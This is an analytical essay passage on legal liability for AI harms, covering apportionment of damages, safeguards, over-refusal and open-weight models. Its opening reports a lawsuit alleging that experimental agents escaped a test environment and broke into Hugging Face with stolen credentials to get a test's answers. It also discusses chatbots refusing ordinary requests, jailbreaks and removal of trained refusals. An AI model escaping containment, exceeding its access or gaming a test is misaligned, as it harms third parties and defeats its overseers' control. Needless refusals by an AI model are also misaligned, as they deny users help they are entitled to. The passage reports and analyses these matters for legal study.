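The clearest recent example of the agent's case is a suit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has acknowledged that its experimental models escaped from a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. The company said that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

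The rest of the state's account consists of allegations that no court has tested. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments, and that OpenAI missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports two further claims: that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators after disclosing only 27 publicly.

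OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards. Hugging Face said the agents had apparently been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that they accessed five customer datasets.

If these facts are right, no outside user misused anything, and the agents were trying to do well on a test that OpenAI had set. "Malfunction" fairly describes agents that broke into a stranger's computers to get the answers, and the barriers that failed to contain them. It doesn't fit the safeguards that OpenAI allegedly removed, because a safeguard that isn't there cannot malfunction, so that part of the complaint is about OpenAI's decision to remove them. There can be good reasons to do so, since testing a model that refuses to hack reveals little about how well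 it can hack. But a developer that removes the refusals has to rely much more on isolation and monitoring.

Product liability law would probably not apply, because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the experimental models. A negligence claim could still proceed, but Ramakrishnan warns that negligence law often does not cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in that damaged nothing.

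The suit may never settle which label is right. California is suing under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares. It wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation, rather than damages for Hugging Face. Bernard and Hendrix report that in another group of suits against OpenAI, filed in October, Iowa brought a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

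### Who pays if the user cannot?

When an injury involves both misuse and malfunction, a court may have to divide the damages between the user and the developer. Suppose the novice injures a stranger, the damages are $1 million, and a jury assigns 60 percent of the responsibility to the novice and 40 percent to the developer. If both can pay, the stranger receives $600,000 from the novice and $400,000 from the developer.

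Suppose the novice has no money. Where liability is "several", each defendant owes only its own share, so the stranger receives $400,000. Where it is "joint and several", each defendant owes the whole amount, so the stranger can collect $1 million from the developer. The developer can then claim $600,000 from the novice, but will probably never recover it.

California has a mixed rule for personal injuries. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but each owes only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain. If $700,000 of the stranger's damages are economic, the developer owes

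$700,000 + 0.4 × $300,000 = $820,000

The choice of rule can matter more than the percentages. If lawyers persuade the jury to cut the developer's share from 40 to 20 percent, the stranger recovers $200,000 less under several liability but the same amount under joint liability.

Joint liability can be harsh on a developer that was only slightly at fault. Some states therefore impose it only on defendants whose share of fault reaches a threshold, often around half, and in those states this developer would owe just $400,000. The American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment instead makes a defendant jointly liable if its fault was failing to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong. That rule fits a careless failure to maintain a filter against weapons instructions, because such a filter exists to protect strangers from deliberate attacks. The rule also leads to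 much the same result as Article 13 of the EU's Directive.

Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* suggests going further and making a hosting provider and a user jointly liable, whether or not they took reasonable care. That would help the novice's victim, but it could make a company pay in full for what the expert did, however good its safeguards were.

### Does this punish developers for building safeguards?

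One objection to the two-question approach is that a safeguard can fail only if the developer has one. Geistfeld (2026) calls this problem a "perfection tax" in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*. If courts compare a guardrail with what its developer intended, every harmful answer that gets through is a malfunction, and the companies that tried hardest to prevent harm pay the most.

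The objection is right about that rule but not about the alternatives. Suppose two companies each receive 1,000 harmful requests, and each answered request causes $10,000 of harm on average. The first company's filter stops 950, as many as anyone could reasonably expect. The second company has no filter and has never promised one.

| What a company must pay for | Company with a filter | Company without one |
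|---|---|---|
| Departures from its own stated design | $500,000 | $0 |
| Harm that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped | $0 | $9.5 million |
| All harm | $500,000 | $10 million |

Only the first rule rewards a company that did nothing. Courts can avoid penalizing developers that promise or build stronger safeguards by holding every developer to the same external standard.

Geistfeld judges malfunction by what consumers expect. Consumers who have received an adequate warning do not expect a guardrail to remove every danger, so harm alone does not prove a malfunction. This test works well for users, but less well for strangers, who have seen no warning. A company might also try to lower everyone's expectations with frightening notices. A standard based on feasible safeguards is harder for the company to influence.

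Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence law, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that following best practices for testing and safeguards will offer some protection in court. They can't make that argument if the company must pay regardless of the precautions it took.

Developers would still have some reason to avoid testing. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harms someone if it didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or if it never hired independent investigators. Criminal law would help less. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a developer could be negligent if it foresaw a cyberattack and installed no safety features, but notes that common-law courts are reluctant to treat a failure to act as a crime.

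### Would chatbots refuse too much?

A developer that fears lawsuits can make its chatbot refuse anything remotely risky. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which Ramakrishnan quotes, contrast the frank help of a knowledgeable friend with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability".

A developer that had to pay for all the harm from jailbreaks could find it cheaper to refuse useful requests, as in Ramakrishnan's example of medicine doses. This is a good argument against making developers pay for every jailbreak, but not against making them pay for one they left unfixed when they could have blocked it without much inconvenience to anyone else.

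Even under a rule based on reasonable safeguards, courts will probably underestimate what users lose from needless refusals. The jury will see one badly injured person but none of the thousands who had to rephrase a question about their medicine. The developer should therefore present evidence of how many harmless requests the proposed safeguard would refuse, and judges should tell juries to consider it.

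Refusing is also only one kind of safeguard. A person in distress may need a chatbot that keeps talking to them, stops discussing methods of self-harm and puts them in touch with someone who can help. A blunt refusal could be almost as bad for them as a harmful answer, so a court should not assume that the chatbot that refuses most often is the safest.

### When anyone can remove the safeguards

The two-question approach works less well when a developer has published a model's weights. If a user only types a jailbreak prompt into an unaltered copy, a court can still ask the usual questions about the model's trained refusals. But the developer cannot monitor the conversation, suspend the account or repair copies already downloaded. A jailbreak that became widely known a year after release is therefore weaker evidence against this developer than against one that runs its model as an online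 service. A business that hosts a copy may be able to add a filter, so some of the responsibility could shift to that business.

If the user has retrained the model until it refuses nothing, the model has no safeguard left that could malfunction. The misuse is obvious, and the remaining question is whether it was reasonable to publish the weights. The developer knew that people could remove the refusals, so it should have assessed the risk of release by assuming that someone would.

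Asking how much a model's answer added to what a person could already get is more useful for models released for download than in most other cases. A new model gives a criminal very little if five equally capable ones are already free to download. But publishing the first model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon could add a great deal of risk, and no later update can undo the release.

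Ramakrishnan notes that publishing a model's weights also has benefits, since it lets independent researchers study how the model works and may reduce the market power of a few large companies. It could therefore be reasonable to publish a model even if it is certain to contribute to some crimes.

Ramakrishnan also points out that developers can have a legal incentive to release a model for download, even though this is riskier than offering it as an online service. An online service can keep logs that show whether an attacker used it, but with a downloaded model, victims may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Under negligence law, the developer at least has to weigh this advantage against a greater chance that a jury will find the release careless.

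A court might not excuse a developer merely because a criminal made the last decision. In a 2008 case about a man who died from anthrax sent through the post, Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory holding such material has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. If a laboratory can be liable for carelessly letting someone steal dangerous material, a developer should at least need a good reason to release a dangerous model to everybody. But most published models are far less dangerous than anthrax, and a court should ask for evidence that the model in question had dangerous abilities that people could not easily get elsewhere.

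People who modify or build on a developer's model need separate treatment. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly retrains a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed. The university may be liable, but the original developer should not be unless it had reason to expect such carelessness. In another, a hobbyist builds a free application on a published model without knowing that the model handles suicidal users badly. Product law can hold everyone in a commercial chain of distribution liable for a defect, and Ramakrishnan thinks it would be much less fair to apply that rule to the hobbyist than to the developer. Someone who removes a model's refusals and then offers it to the public should be treated differently, because that person has chosen to supply the capability without the safeguard.
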